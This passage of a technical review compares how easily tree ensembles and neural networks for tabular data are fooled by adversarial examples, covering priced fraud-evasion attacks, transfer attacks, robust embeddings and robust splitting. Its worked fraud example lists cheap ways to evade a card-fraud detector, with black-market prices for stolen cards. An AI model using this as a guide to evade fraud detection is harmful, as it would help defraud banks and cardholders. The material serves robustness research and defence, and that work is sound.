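The table below describes an invented $200 card payment that a detector correctly flags as fraud. Each feature is scaled to between 0 and 1, and the L-infinity budget is 0.05. The prices are estimates from *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), based partly on online shops and black-market listings.

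| Feature | Value | Range or coding | What the budget allows | What the fraudster can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments today | 3 | 0 to 40 | 1 to 5, including 3.7 | Whole numbers only |
| Payments this week | 4 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 9 | Never fewer than today's |
| Months since the card's first use | 2 | 0 to 120 | 0 to 8 | Nothing, with this card |
| Device | Android | 4 codes, 1/3 apart | No change | Any device for $0.10 |
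| Email domain | A small provider | 61 codes, 1/60 apart | The three codes on either side | yahoo.com for $0.12, earthlink.net for $50 |
| Card brand | Visa | 4 codes, 1/3 apart | No change | Another stolen card for $20 to $25 |

The budget allows an impossible combination of five payments today and none this week. It also allows the card to become six months older, but rules out a change of device, which costs ten cents. It allows the email domain to change to any domain with a neighbouring code, even one that nobody can register any more. Giving each category its own yes-or-no feature doesn't solve the problem, because every switch between categories then counts as the same size of change, whatever it costs.

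A fraudster who uses a new device and a yahoo.com address spends $0.22 and makes a profit of $199.78 if the payment goes through. Adding a $20 card lowers the profit to $179.78, and for a $15 payment the card wouldn't be worth buying. Kireev and colleagues account for this by letting the budget depend on the record. The attacker spends at most g(x) − τ, where g(x) is the gain from the fraud and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept.

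Unlike a distance, the price of changing a feature can also depend on the direction of the change. In data on bank-account applications, replacing a valid phone number with an invalid one costs about $0.10, and the reverse costs $10. The number of email addresses that an applicant has used on one device can only go up.

To make altered records obey the rules of the data, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* turns each rule into a penalty that is zero if the record satisfies it and grows with the violation. The rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts becomes max(0, open − total), so seven open accounts out of five give a penalty of 2. The attack then searches for changes that raise the model's loss while keeping the penalties at zero. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran attacks with and without such rules on more than 200 networks. Among networks with ordinary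 training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them.

### The same search and budget for both families

Kireev and colleagues designed their 2022 attack to need only the model's score, so it works on trees and networks alike. Like the greedy attack by Kantchelian and colleagues, it changes one feature at a time, but it takes prices into account. At each step, it makes the affordable change with the largest

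(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t),

where v is the record before the change, t is the record after it and f is the score for the class that the attacker wants. In other words, it buys the change that moves the score furthest per dollar.

This greedy rule comes close to finding the lowest-cost attack. On TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, its successful attacks cost on average 1.03 times the minimum found by exhaustive search. The average over TabNet, XGBoost and logistic regression was 1.80 times the minimum, although the median was 1. The rule must therefore have done worse on at least one of the other two models. On TabNet, it also succeeded more often and at lower cost than an attack that followed the gradient, so having a gradient may be less of an advantage on tables than on images.

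In 2023, Kireev and colleagues used the same attack on TabNet and four tree ensembles. The IEEE-CIS data describe card payments, and the attacker could change the email domain, device and card type. The BAF data describe applications for bank accounts. The Credit data describe simulated card purchases, where the attacker could also travel to another city at $0.10 per kilometre. The attacker's budgets covered most of the possible changes. Each table cell shows accuracy before and after the attack.

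| Model | IEEE-CIS, $10 | BAF, $1 | Credit, $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.6% → 48.0% | 72.3% → 42.8% | 78.0% → 55.2% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 81.2% → 53.9% | 74.1% → 49.2% | 83.1% → 69.9% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 76.5% → 51.1% | 74.4% → 48.2% | 83.3% → 71.7% |
| Boosted stumps | 66.9% → 44.7% | 74.1% → 46.8% | 82.1% → 70.9% |
| TabNet | 79.0% → 40.1% | 75.5% → 48.3% | 83.1% → 70.6% |

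TabNet has the lowest robust accuracy on IEEE-CIS. On BAF and Credit, it is within two points of every boosted model, and the random forest does worst. The forest's accuracy drops 23 points on Credit, about twice as much as the other models'. So on Credit, the forest differed more from the boosted models than TabNet did.

These robust accuracies may make the models look safer than they are. Half of the records in each dataset are legitimate, and the attacker alters only the fraudulent ones. If the accuracies average over both classes, the unaltered half contributes about 40 points for a model that is right about 80% of the time. TabNet's 40.1% on IEEE-CIS would then mean that nearly all frauds could get through. This agrees with the 2022 study, in which close to 100% of test examples could fool a TabNet model on the same data. Averaging would also halve the differences between models in how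 well they detect altered frauds.

The 2022 study also measured profit. On IEEE-CIS, a successful attack earned between about $10 and $125 on average, depending on the model, and TabNet was the most profitable target. Logistic regression was harder to fool, with an attack success rate at least 50 percentage points lower than TabNet's, but its robustness is of little use because it was right only 62% of the time.

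### Trees, networks and foundation models under one attack

The strongest attack in *Tabular Bench* is the Constrained Adaptive Attack. It starts with a gradient attack that keeps altered records within the rules of the dataset. For records on which this fails, it runs a genetic search, which repeatedly recombines the best records from a population of altered ones. Both *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* and *Tabular Bench* tested only neural networks. In *Tabular Bench*, results varied widely among five kinds of network with ordinary training. On data about hijacked computers, all five were at least 95% accurate before the attack. Under attack, accuracy was 95.3% for two of them, 94.1% for the third, 40.8% for the fourth and 0% for TabNet. On malware data with 24,222 features, no network fell below 93%. The models may be robust, or the attack may work poorly with so many features.

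Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, added trees to the comparison, along with two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These are transformers trained on many synthetic tables. To make a prediction for a new table, they read its labelled rows as context and don't change their weights.

The study used three datasets: loans from Lending Club, web addresses that may be phishing, and intensive-care patients. The attack budget was 0.5, which *Tabular Bench* measures as L2 distance. The scores below are the share of the attacked class that the model classifies correctly before and after the attack.

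| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG (network that selects features) | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| VIME (network with a pre-trained encoder) | 67.1% → 2.8% | 92.5% → 47.1% | 72.3% → 50.3% |
| RLN (network with very sparse weights) | 68.1% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 10.6% | 77.5% → 60.9% |
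| TabTransformer | 70.2% → 5.6% | 93.6% → 8.3% | 75.5% → 46.0% |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

STG beats both tree ensembles on every dataset, and TabNet loses to both on every dataset. How the other networks compare with the trees depends on the dataset. On loans, XGBoost and the random forest appear more robust than four of the five specialised networks, but on intensive-care data three of those four beat both trees. STG's lead is probably real, although *Tabular Bench* reports only 50.3% for it on the intensive-care data, which would still be well above XGBoost's 35.7%.

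Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised models. This is true in comparison with STG, but compared with XGBoost, the two foundation models are about equally robust on loans, slightly more robust on phishing and slightly less robust on intensive care. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that TabPFN still outperforms XGBoost when the data contain poisoned or noisy entries, but corrupted data are a different threat from a small change to one input at prediction time.

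Scoring only the attacked class can mislead, because a model that assigns every record to that class gets 100% under any attack. This happened with a version of TabNet that Djilani and colleagues trained to resist attack on home-loan data. The opposite tendency, rarely predicting the attacked class, may explain the forest's poor result on intensive-care data. The forest was 90.8% accurate overall, compared with 80.7% for XGBoost, but it recognised only half of the patients in the attacked class. When it did assign a patient to that class, it may have done so with little margin, so a small change to the record could reverse the decision. A different cutoff might have given the same trees a better score under attack.

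The attack was also weaker on trees. Its gradient half can't run on a random forest or XGBoost, so Djilani and colleagues attacked them with only the genetic search. When they varied the number of search iterations for the models other than foundation models, the number mattered mainly on the phishing data and for the two tree ensembles. This suggests that the main experiment's 100 iterations were too few to find most of the adversarial examples for trees.

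Gradient attacks can fail on networks too. On the phishing data, TabICL scored 82.9% against the gradient half of the attack alone and 20.2% once the search was added. A test that used only gradients would have made TabICL look far more robust than XGBoost.

### Direct attacks and borrowed ones

An attacker without a gradient can also attack a neural network, called a surrogate, and try the resulting examples on the trees. This works if the two models make similar mistakes, but a failed attack is weak evidence that the trees are robust, because the examples were made to fool a different model. Djilani and colleagues tested the adversarial examples made for each model on all the others. The table shows what remained of the trees' scores under the direct attack and under examples made for the eight other models.

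| Target | Before attack | Direct attack | Strongest borrowed attack | Weakest borrowed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, loans | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% (VIME) | 55.4% (STG) |
| XGBoost, loans | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% (VIME) | 58.5% (STG) |
| Forest, phishing | 95.9% | 48.3% | 76.3% (RLN) | 87.5% (TabNet) |
| XGBoost, phishing | 97.4% | 16.3% | 46.6% (TabTransformer) | 77.9% (TabNet) |
| Forest, intensive care | 49.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% (TabNet) | 47.2% (STG) |
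| XGBoost, intensive care | 80.4% | 35.7% | 56.7% (TabICL) | 73.2% (STG) |

On the phishing data, testing only with adversarial examples borrowed from surrogate models overstates how robust the tree models are. These examples never lower the forest's score below 76%, but the direct attack lowers it to 48%. For XGBoost, even the best surrogate leaves a score nearly three times as high as the direct attack does.

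The forest's result on loans is more surprising. Examples made for VIME lower its score to 6.5%, while attacking the forest directly lowers it only to 27.5%. Examples made for RLN and TabTransformer also lower it further than the direct attack does. The direct attack therefore missed many adversarial examples within the same budget, and 6.5% is the better estimate of the forest's robustness. With that estimate, the forest's apparent lead over XGBoost disappears, and its lead over most of the networks shrinks to a few points or nothing.

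A likely reason is that the gradient attack on these networks can move many features at once in a useful direction. On the loan data, the gradient half alone had already lowered VIME to 3.6% and RLN to 0.2%. If the forest relies on some of the same features, those combined changes can carry a record across many split thresholds, whereas a search on the forest itself has little to guide it to the right combination. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the results in an earlier section, where the leaf search beat changing one feature at a time.

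Adversarial examples made for tree ensembles transfer poorly to other models. On the intensive-care data, examples made for the random forest did not change the scores of RLN and STG. On the phishing data, examples made for XGBoost lowered the random forest's score only from 95.9% to 78.8%. Two tree ensembles trained on the same table can therefore have quite different weaknesses.

### Categories that a tree can't tell apart

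Most of the cheap changes in the invented fraud record are changes of category, and a decision tree can split between any two category codes. If gmail.com appears slightly more often in fraudulent payments than yahoo.com, the tree may separate them, even though anyone can switch between them for a few cents. A robust model should ignore that difference but still use email domains that are expensive or impossible to obtain.

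In 2023, Kireev and colleagues got trees to do this with a three-step method that uses the first layer of a neural network. That layer replaces each category with an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network learns during training.

1. Train the network and its embeddings in alternation. The rest of the network learns from unaltered records, while the embeddings learn from adversarial ones. To get a gradient, the attack during training may use mixtures such as 70% gmail.com and 30% yahoo.com, but the mixture still has to respect the prices.
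2. Merge embeddings that are very close together, and replace each group with its average.
3. Train a forest or boosted trees in the ordinary way on the merged embeddings.

Numerical features are first sorted into ten bins, then go through the same process. If gmail.com and yahoo.com end up in one group, the tree receives the same numbers for both, so no split can separate them and switching between them doesn't change the model's prediction.

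Merging is essential because a tree can separate even two nearly identical embeddings. For boosted stumps on the BAF data, robust accuracy was 48.3% without merging and up to 70.9% with it. Merging random embeddings gave at most 47.3%, so the gain depends on learning which categories belong together.

The next table compares this method with adversarial training of TabNet, at the same budgets as before.

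| Model | IEEE-CIS, $10 | BAF, $1 | Credit, $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, robust embeddings | 81.0% → 81.0% | 65.8% → 65.8% | 73.4% → 66.7% |
| LightGBM, robust embeddings | 79.3% → 78.5% | 68.1% → 67.5% | 79.6% → 72.5% |
| TabNet, robust embeddings | 69.0% → 61.9% | 69.9% → 67.9% | 82.1% → 71.5% |
| TabNet, adversarial training | 74.9% → 72.6% | 70.9% → 70.4% | 72.8% → 72.6% |

On IEEE-CIS, the forest's robust accuracy rises from 48.0% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered data falls by 2.6 points. It is more accurate than the adversarially trained TabNet with or without an attack. On BAF, TabNet is slightly ahead, but using embeddings from a newer network, FT-Transformer, raises LightGBM's accuracy under attack to 71.4% and eliminates TabNet's lead. On Credit, LightGBM matches TabNet under attack and is almost seven points more accurate without one, but its gain in robustness is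 small because ordinary LightGBM already had 69.9% accuracy under attack.

The trees achieved these results while still using some features that an attacker can change. In 2022, Kireev and colleagues tested a cruder defence, which drops all such features. It makes a model immune by design, but it lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on IEEE-CIS and from 68.0% to 55.6%, little better than guessing, on a home-loan dataset. Robust embeddings can avoid much of this loss because they preserve the distinction between two feature values when switching from one to the other costs more than an attacker can afford. The protection depends on the assumed prices staying accurate. If a rare email domain becomes cheap, the trees will still rely on it until someone retrains them.

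Training also changes the ranking of networks. In Djilani and colleagues' study, adversarial training raised RLN's score under attack on the loan data from 0% to 63.0%, and TabTransformer's from 5.6% to 69.9%. For TabPFNv2, replacing rows of its context with adversarial ones raised the score from 9.0% to 41.2% without changing the model's weights. The study didn't include trees trained to resist attack, so it doesn't show whether they would do as well.

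### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies settles which family is easier to fool. Kireev and colleagues came closest in 2023 because they used the same attack, prices and budget for all models. But they compared the tree ensembles with only one kind of ordinarily trained network, and their greedy search can miss adversarial examples. Djilani and colleagues tested more networks but used a stronger attack on the networks than on the trees.

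On some fraud data, a researcher could avoid the problem of unequal attacks. In IEEE-CIS, the attacker can change only three features, all categorical. With 60 email domains, 3 devices and 4 card types, each payment would have only 720 possible versions. The researcher could run every version the attacker can afford through each model, tree or network, and find exactly which successful attack is cheapest.

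Larger tables require different methods for the two families. For tree ensembles of moderate size, exact search is still possible with an integer program, which can include the price of changing each feature and linear rules between features. For networks, certificates combined with gradient attacks, genetic search and adversarial examples transferred from other models would give a range for robustness, as in the 2019 image comparisons. Only an exact tree result outside that range would show which model was more robust on that dataset.

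The models would also need similar accuracy on unaltered records and cutoffs that give the same false alarm rate. Training each model several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance. The researcher could plot the share of frauds that get through at budgets from a few cents to several hundred dollars, rather than choosing one budget, because a forest might be safer against someone who can spend $1 and a network against someone who can spend $100.

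## Why do ordinarily trained trees place inputs so near a change of decision?

Ordinary training leaves inputs close to a change of decision for at least two reasons. First, it chooses splits without regard to how far the training examples lie from the threshold. Second, an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, so small changes to many features can all push the score the same way. The evidence for the first reason is stronger, because researchers have changed how trees choose their splits and measured the effect. The second follows from arithmetic, but it is less clear how much of the fragility of real ensembles it explains.

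### Split scores ignore distance

A common way to score a split is the Gini impurity. If a split sends n_L of n training examples left and n_R right, its impurity is

(n_L/n) · 2p_L(1 − p_L) + (n_R/n) · 2p_R(1 − p_R),

where p_L and p_R are the shares of one class on each side. Training keeps the split with the lowest impurity, which is 0 if the split separates the classes perfectly. The formula contains only counts. Chen and colleagues describe split scores in general as functions of the two sets of examples that a split creates, and note that most tree-learning algorithms ignore the distances between data points.

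Suppose a pixel is black (0) in all training images of a 2 and white (1) in all training images of a 6. Splitting at 0.01, 0.50 or 0.99 then gives the same impurity of 0. With a threshold of 0.50, every image is 0.50 away from the other side, but with 0.01, the 2s are only 0.01 away. Many programs choose the midpoint between the two values by convention, since it has no better impurity than the other thresholds.

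The midpoint doesn't help when a few examples lie inside the gap. For example, 50 images of a 2 might all be black at this pixel, while 47 of 50 images of a 6 are white and the other three are a very dark grey of 0.04. A threshold of 0.50 puts the three dark 6s on the wrong side and has an impurity of 0.057. A threshold of 0.02 separates all 100 images and has an impurity of 0, so ordinary training selects it. If an attacker can change the pixel by up to 0.3, the split at 0.50 still classifies 97 images correctly, but the split at 0.02 classifies only 47 correctly.

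The same thing happens when training chooses between features. Chen and colleagues constructed an example with ten points in which a split on one feature is 80% accurate and a split on the other is 70% accurate. Ordinary training chooses the first split because it is more accurate, but all ten points lie so close to its threshold that an attacker can reduce its accuracy to 0%. The second split would remain 70% accurate under any attack within the same budget.

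### Where ordinary and robust trees put their thresholds

Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the split thresholds of three boosted models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The ordinary model often splits very close to 0 or 1, so a tiny change can move a black or white pixel across the threshold. The model trained with robust splitting, which scores each split after the worst allowed movement of the training points, almost always splits between 0.3 and 0.7. A change of up to 0.3 can't move a pure black or white pixel across a threshold in that range.

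Robust splitting cut the robust test error on this task from 89.6% to 3.8% and raised the ordinary test error only from 0.4% to 0.7%. This is good evidence that the way training chooses splits causes much of the fragility. It doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds' positions, because robust splitting also changes which pixels the trees test and their leaf values.

The third model shows that those other choices matter. Andriushchenko and Hein trained it on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial examples but chose its splits in the usual way. It also splits close to 0 and 1, yet its robust test error is 15.1%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore didn't require keeping thresholds away from the extremes. It may have come from the trees relying on different pixels or spreading their reliance over more of them. A more direct test would be to move each threshold in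 an ordinary model to a safer position, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the robust error again.

Features such as income have no wide gap in which to put a threshold, but a single threshold endangers few inputs. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change a value by at most 0.01 can push only about 2% of inputs across it. An ensemble has many more thresholds. If 50 are spread evenly across the feature, every value between the first and the last is within 0.01 of a threshold. The digit models that Chen and colleagues trained have room for 51,000 comparisons on 784 pixels, or about 65 per pixel. Crossing one threshold usually changes the total score only a little, so the attacker must cross many that move the score in the same direction.

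### How small steps add up

A model of 100 stumps can show the effect. Each stump tests a different feature, adding 0.01 to the score if the feature is at least 0.5 and subtracting 0.01 otherwise. An input with 60 features at 0.52 and 40 well below 0.5 has a positive score of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

An attacker now lowers the 60 features by the same amount. For the first 0.02, the score stays at 0.20 and its gradient is zero. Just past 0.02, all 60 features have crossed their thresholds and the score is −1.0.

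The attacker needs to move only 11 of the 60 features. Each crossing lowers the score by 0.02, so ten bring it to zero and an eleventh makes it negative. The L0 distance is therefore 11, the L1 distance is just over 0.22, and the L2 distance is just over 0.066. The L-infinity distance is just over 0.02 whether 11 features move or 60.

When stumps have equal votes and use separate features, an attacker who faces a lead of m votes has to flip k = ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 votes, where the brackets mean rounding down. The L-infinity distance to a change of decision is then the k-th smallest gap between a feature and its threshold among the stumps that vote for the winning side. Here m is 20, k is 11 and all the gaps are 0.02, so the distance is 0.02.

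Voting helps to the extent that the k-th smallest gap is larger than the smallest. If the 60 gaps were 0.005, 0.010 and so on up to 0.300, the attacker would have to move features by just over 0.055 instead of 0.005. But when all the gaps are 0.02, the vote gives no protection under L-infinity. Adding more stumps of the same kind doesn't change this. With 1,000 stumps, 600 of which test features at 0.52, the L0 distance rises to 101 while the L-infinity distance stays just over 0.02.

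There are signs that this happens in real ensembles. On the diabetes data, a forest's average adversarial distance was only a fifth larger than a single tree's. For boosted trees on all ten digits, Zhang and colleagues measured average distances of 0.207 in L1 and 0.014 in L-infinity. The L1 size of a change can't exceed its L-infinity size times the number of pixels it alters. If the L1 figure is close to the true minimum, the nearest adversarial examples in L-infinity must therefore alter about 15 pixels or more on average. So the attack on this model combines small changes, although this doesn't tell us how near the inputs would be to a wrong decision if the changes couldn't add up.

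### A large score with a small distance

The functional margin of an input is yF(x), the score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. The geometric margin is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. The hundred stumps show how little the first can reveal about the second:

| Input | Functional margin | Votes to flip | L-infinity distance (just over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 features at 0.52, 40 at 0.05 | 0.20 | 11 | 0.02 |
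| All 100 features at 0.52 | 1.00 | 51 | 0.02 |
| 51 features at 0.95, 49 at 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.45 |

All the stumps agree on the second input, giving it the highest possible score, but it is no safer under L-infinity than the first. The third input is classified correctly by the narrowest possible vote, but is more than 20 times as far from a wrong decision.

SortNet and similar models limit how fast their scores can change, so a large lead for the top class guarantees a minimum distance to the nearest change of decision. Tree ensembles have no such limit, because their scores jump by a fixed amount when an input crosses a threshold, however small the step. Certifying an input to a tree ensemble therefore requires checking the thresholds around it.

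Boosting increases the functional margin, yF(x). Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, exp(−yF(x)), which falls from 0.82 to 0.37 when the functional margin rises from 0.2 to 1. The loss is the same wherever the input lies inside its box. Doubling every leaf value doubles all the functional margins and lowers the loss of every correctly classified example without moving the decision boundary. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that earlier papers on "robust boosting" used "robust" to mean having a large functional margin or being resistant to outliers. In their two-dimensional illustration, the ordinary and robust models all classify every training point correctly, but the ordinary models' boundaries pass very close to some of the points.

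### When many trees depend on the same feature

Each feature in the hundred-stump example affects one vote. If all 100 stumps tested the same feature, with thresholds between 0.50 and 0.52, an attacker could flip every vote by lowering that feature from 0.52 to just below 0.50. The L0 distance would be 1 instead of 11. Trees trained on similar data tend to favour the same informative features, which plausibly makes forests and boosted models easier to fool.

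The pruning method of Calzavara and colleagues is a partial test because it keeps the thresholds on a feature far enough apart that an attacker can use the feature against only one tree. They report that the pruned ensembles were more robust than traditional ones and somewhat less accurate. But pruning also removes parts of the trees, so the gain in robustness may not come only from the spacing. Spacing also can't prevent small changes to many features from adding up. For example, the hundred stumps on separate features meet the spacing condition for every budget but still fail at a budget of just over 0.02.

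In a master's thesis, *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, Buijs (2020) looked for causes by comparing 100 single trees on each of two datasets. The attacker altered only malicious records, and Buijs measured the size of the changes in L1. On the diabetes data, trees that required the attacker to alter more features also tended to require larger changes (rank correlation 0.57), but on the wine data the correlation was −0.25. Even the positive result is weak evidence, because L1 adds up the changes to all features and so tends to grow with the number of features altered.

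Buijs also examined the shortest distance between leaves that predict "malicious" and leaves that predict "benign". The average distance was the same for all trees, so Buijs couldn't test whether a larger distance makes a tree more robust. On both datasets, a third factor, the share of malicious training examples in "benign" leaves, correlated with the rate at which trees missed malicious records. But a malicious record that already lands in a "benign" leaf evades detection without being altered, so this factor concerns ordinary accuracy more than adversarial distance.

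### Does depth make it worse?

A deeper tree applies more tests to each input, so the input could be close to more thresholds. If an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to change the result of each test, and the chances are independent, the attacker can change at least one result for 5% of inputs in a tree of depth 1, 19% at depth 4 and 34% at depth 8. Splits far down a tree also rely on fewer training examples, so their thresholds may depend more on chance.

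Depth can also protect an input. A stump changes its output as soon as one feature crosses a threshold, whereas a deeper tree may keep the same output until two or three features have crossed theirs. This may be why Gerlach and colleagues' ordinary forests tended to become easier to fool with depth, while ordinary boosted trees became harder to fool on most of Andriushchenko and Hein's eight tasks.

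After robust training, the deeper trees had a clearer advantage over stumps. Their robust error was lower on seven of the eight tasks, including 3.8% compared with 9.1% on handwritten 2s and 6s. Greater depth alone therefore doesn't make boosted trees fragile, at least up to depth 4, but it may still do harm when training chooses the additional splits without regard to distance.

### Glitches

Some tree ensembles change their output and then change it back over a very small range of inputs. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. Their example is an admissions model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

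Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, with x between the other two. The output at x must be either higher than at both of the others or lower than at both. The size of a glitch is

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|,

where the denominator is the distance along the feature that changes. The size is large if the output jumps far and back again within a short distance. Suppose one stump adds 1 to the score when a feature reaches 0.50, another subtracts 1 when it reaches 0.52, and the remaining trees contribute −0.5. The score is −0.5 below 0.50, +0.5 between the thresholds and −0.5 above them, so the glitch can be almost as large as 1/0.02 = 50.

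A glitch requires at least two thresholds on the same feature. Chandra and colleagues state that the thresholds must belong to different trees, but a single tree that tests the feature twice can also produce a glitch. They prove that checking an ensemble for glitches is NP-complete even if its trees are only four levels deep. Their integer program nevertheless found glitches in almost every model they examined. In a breast cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and rose again within a tiny range of a feature describing dents in cell outlines. More dents usually indicate a higher risk, and three oncologists confirmed the result was an anomaly.

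An input in or just beside a glitch has a small adversarial distance if the oscillation crosses the decision cutoff. But most of the fragility of ordinary ensembles probably has other causes. Searching around test inputs to ten models, Chandra and colleagues found a total of 177 glitches and 5,440 inputs with an adversarial example nearby. The comparison favours adversarial examples, because they may change many features and a glitch only one. The hundred-stump model has no glitches, since raising a feature never lowers its score, but it is still easy to fool.

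Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches occur where training data are scarce, but they haven't tested this. Because they search the whole input space, they can also find glitches at combinations of values that no real patient or applicant would have.

### Equally accurate trees can differ in robustness

If ordinary training ignores the distance from an input to a change of decision, it may pass over models that are just as accurate and more robust. For small trees, researchers can check this by listing the Rashomon set, which contains every tree whose objective is within a small tolerance of the minimum. The objective is usually the training error plus a penalty for each leaf, and the tolerance often corresponds to a loss of one to three percentage points of accuracy.

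*The Rashomon Set Has It All* examined these sets on tabular data from high-stakes applications, using seven measures of qualities such as robustness, fairness and privacy. The sets almost always contained trees that did at least as well on a given measure as trees from methods designed to optimise it. A tree can therefore be more robust and still fit the data accurately, but ordinary training doesn't select for robustness. This fits the first cause well, but trees in the same set can also test different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of threshold placement.

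A tree can match a specialised method and still be fragile. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that single sparse models are inherently fragile. Their proof covers rule lists, which are trees that grow on one side only, for data with yes-or-no features. Suppose the first rule predicts class 0 if feature A is "yes". Every input that the list assigns to class 1 must then have "no" for feature A, so changing that one answer to "yes" flips the decision. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a rule list can have a low robust error only if one class is much more common than the other. Choosing better thresholds can't remove this weakness, because it comes from the shape of the model.

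Hsu and colleagues also made adversarial examples for the best tree in each set and tested the other trees on them. Trees whose predictions differed more from those of the best tree tended to classify more of these examples correctly. So equally accurate trees can be vulnerable to different changes in the input, but a tree that withstands examples made for another may still fail when attacked directly.

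Listing every near-optimal model is feasible here because the trees are small. For ensembles, Andriushchenko and Hein's breast cancer results provide one comparison. Their ordinary and robust boosted trees both misclassify 0.7% of unaltered test records, but at a budget of 0.3, the robust test error is 81.0% for the ordinary trees and 6.6% for the robust ones.

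## How do robust splitting methods train trees to resist attack?

Ordinary training doesn't account for how far the training points lie from a threshold. Researchers have tried to correct this in two ways. One adds adversarial examples to the training data without changing the tree-building algorithm. The other changes how the algorithm scores a split, so that the score reflects the risk of placing a threshold close to many points.

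### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues took the first approach in 2016 and called it adversarial boosting. Before building each new tree, the algorithm attacks the current model, adds the resulting adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and fits the tree to the enlarged set. It uses the greedy L0 attack described earlier for speed. The reported total of more than 11 million adversarial examples is consistent with one per image per round, since 11,876 training images and 1,000 trees would give 11.9 million.

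According to the paper's summary, the model is much harder to fool and no less accurate. But Chen and colleagues point out that its robustness improved only under the L0 norm. Under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, it was noticeably easier to fool than an ordinary model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because boosting never revises a tree after building it. An attack generated in round 500 exploits the first 500 trees, but only later trees can be trained on it. The earliest trees were therefore trained on almost none of the attacks, and they stay in the final model as possible weak points. In a neural network, every weight can change in response to every new attack.

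This may explain why the method gained little, but not why robustness rose in one norm and fell in three others. The choice of training attack is a more likely cause. An L0 attack makes large changes to a few pixels, and a model can resist it by relying a little on each of many pixels. In the hundred-stump example, adding stumps on further features raised the L0 distance but not the L-infinity distance. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, conclude from the same results that the training attacks must closely resemble those the model will face.

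An experiment by Andriushchenko and Hein supports this explanation. They repeated adversarial boosting with an L-infinity attack. The resulting trees had lower robust error under L-infinity than ordinary boosted trees on seven of eight tasks, even though the early trees were fixed, as they were in 2016.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) object in *TREANT* that adversarial boosting lowers the average loss over a mixture of original and altered examples, but doesn't limit the loss from the worst change an attacker could make to each point. The attacker may find a change that never came up in training.

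### Which points can an attacker move?

Robust splitting deals with the worst change directly. A split compares a single feature j with a threshold η. If the attacker has an L-infinity budget of ε, only the points in

ΔI = {i : η − ε ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ η + ε}

can cross the threshold. Chen and colleagues call this the ambiguity set. All other points stay on their side whatever the attacker does.

Ordinary training looks for the feature and threshold with the highest score S. Chen and colleagues instead look for the pair with the highest score after the attacker has done the most damage:

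maximise, over j and η, the minimum of S(j, η, I′) over all I′,

where I′ is any version of the training set in which each point has moved by at most ε per feature. With ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

The minimum is hard to compute. If the ambiguity set has m points, each can go left or right, so there are 2ᵐ possible outcomes. With 30 points, that is more than a billion. Finding the worst outcome is NP-hard in general, and the algorithm would have to do it at every node for roughly every combination of a training point and a feature.

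The problem is much easier when the score depends only on how many points of each class go left and right, because points of the same class are then interchangeable. Two such scores are Gini impurity and information gain, which measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the class. Chen and colleagues prove that the attacker lowers the information gain by making the shares of class 0 and class 1 that go left more similar. If 25% of each class goes left, knowing which side a point is on reveals nothing about its class. Their algorithm finds the outcome with the most similar shares in time proportional to the number of ambiguous points.

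Boosting doesn't allow this shortcut. Each training point i has its own gᵢ and hᵢ, the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's score, and XGBoost rates a split by

S = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ.

G_L and H_L are the sums of gᵢ and hᵢ on the left, G_R and H_R are the sums on the right, and G and H are the sums over all points at the node. The constants λ and γ penalise complex trees. Two points of the same class can have very different derivatives, so the effect on the split depends on which of them the attacker moves.

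For XGBoost, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four outcomes:

- no point moves
- all ambiguous points go right
- all ambiguous points go left
- all ambiguous points change sides

The method approximates the true minimum with the lowest of the four scores. This takes constant time per candidate split, and the rest of XGBoost stays the same.

### Three ways to split eight points

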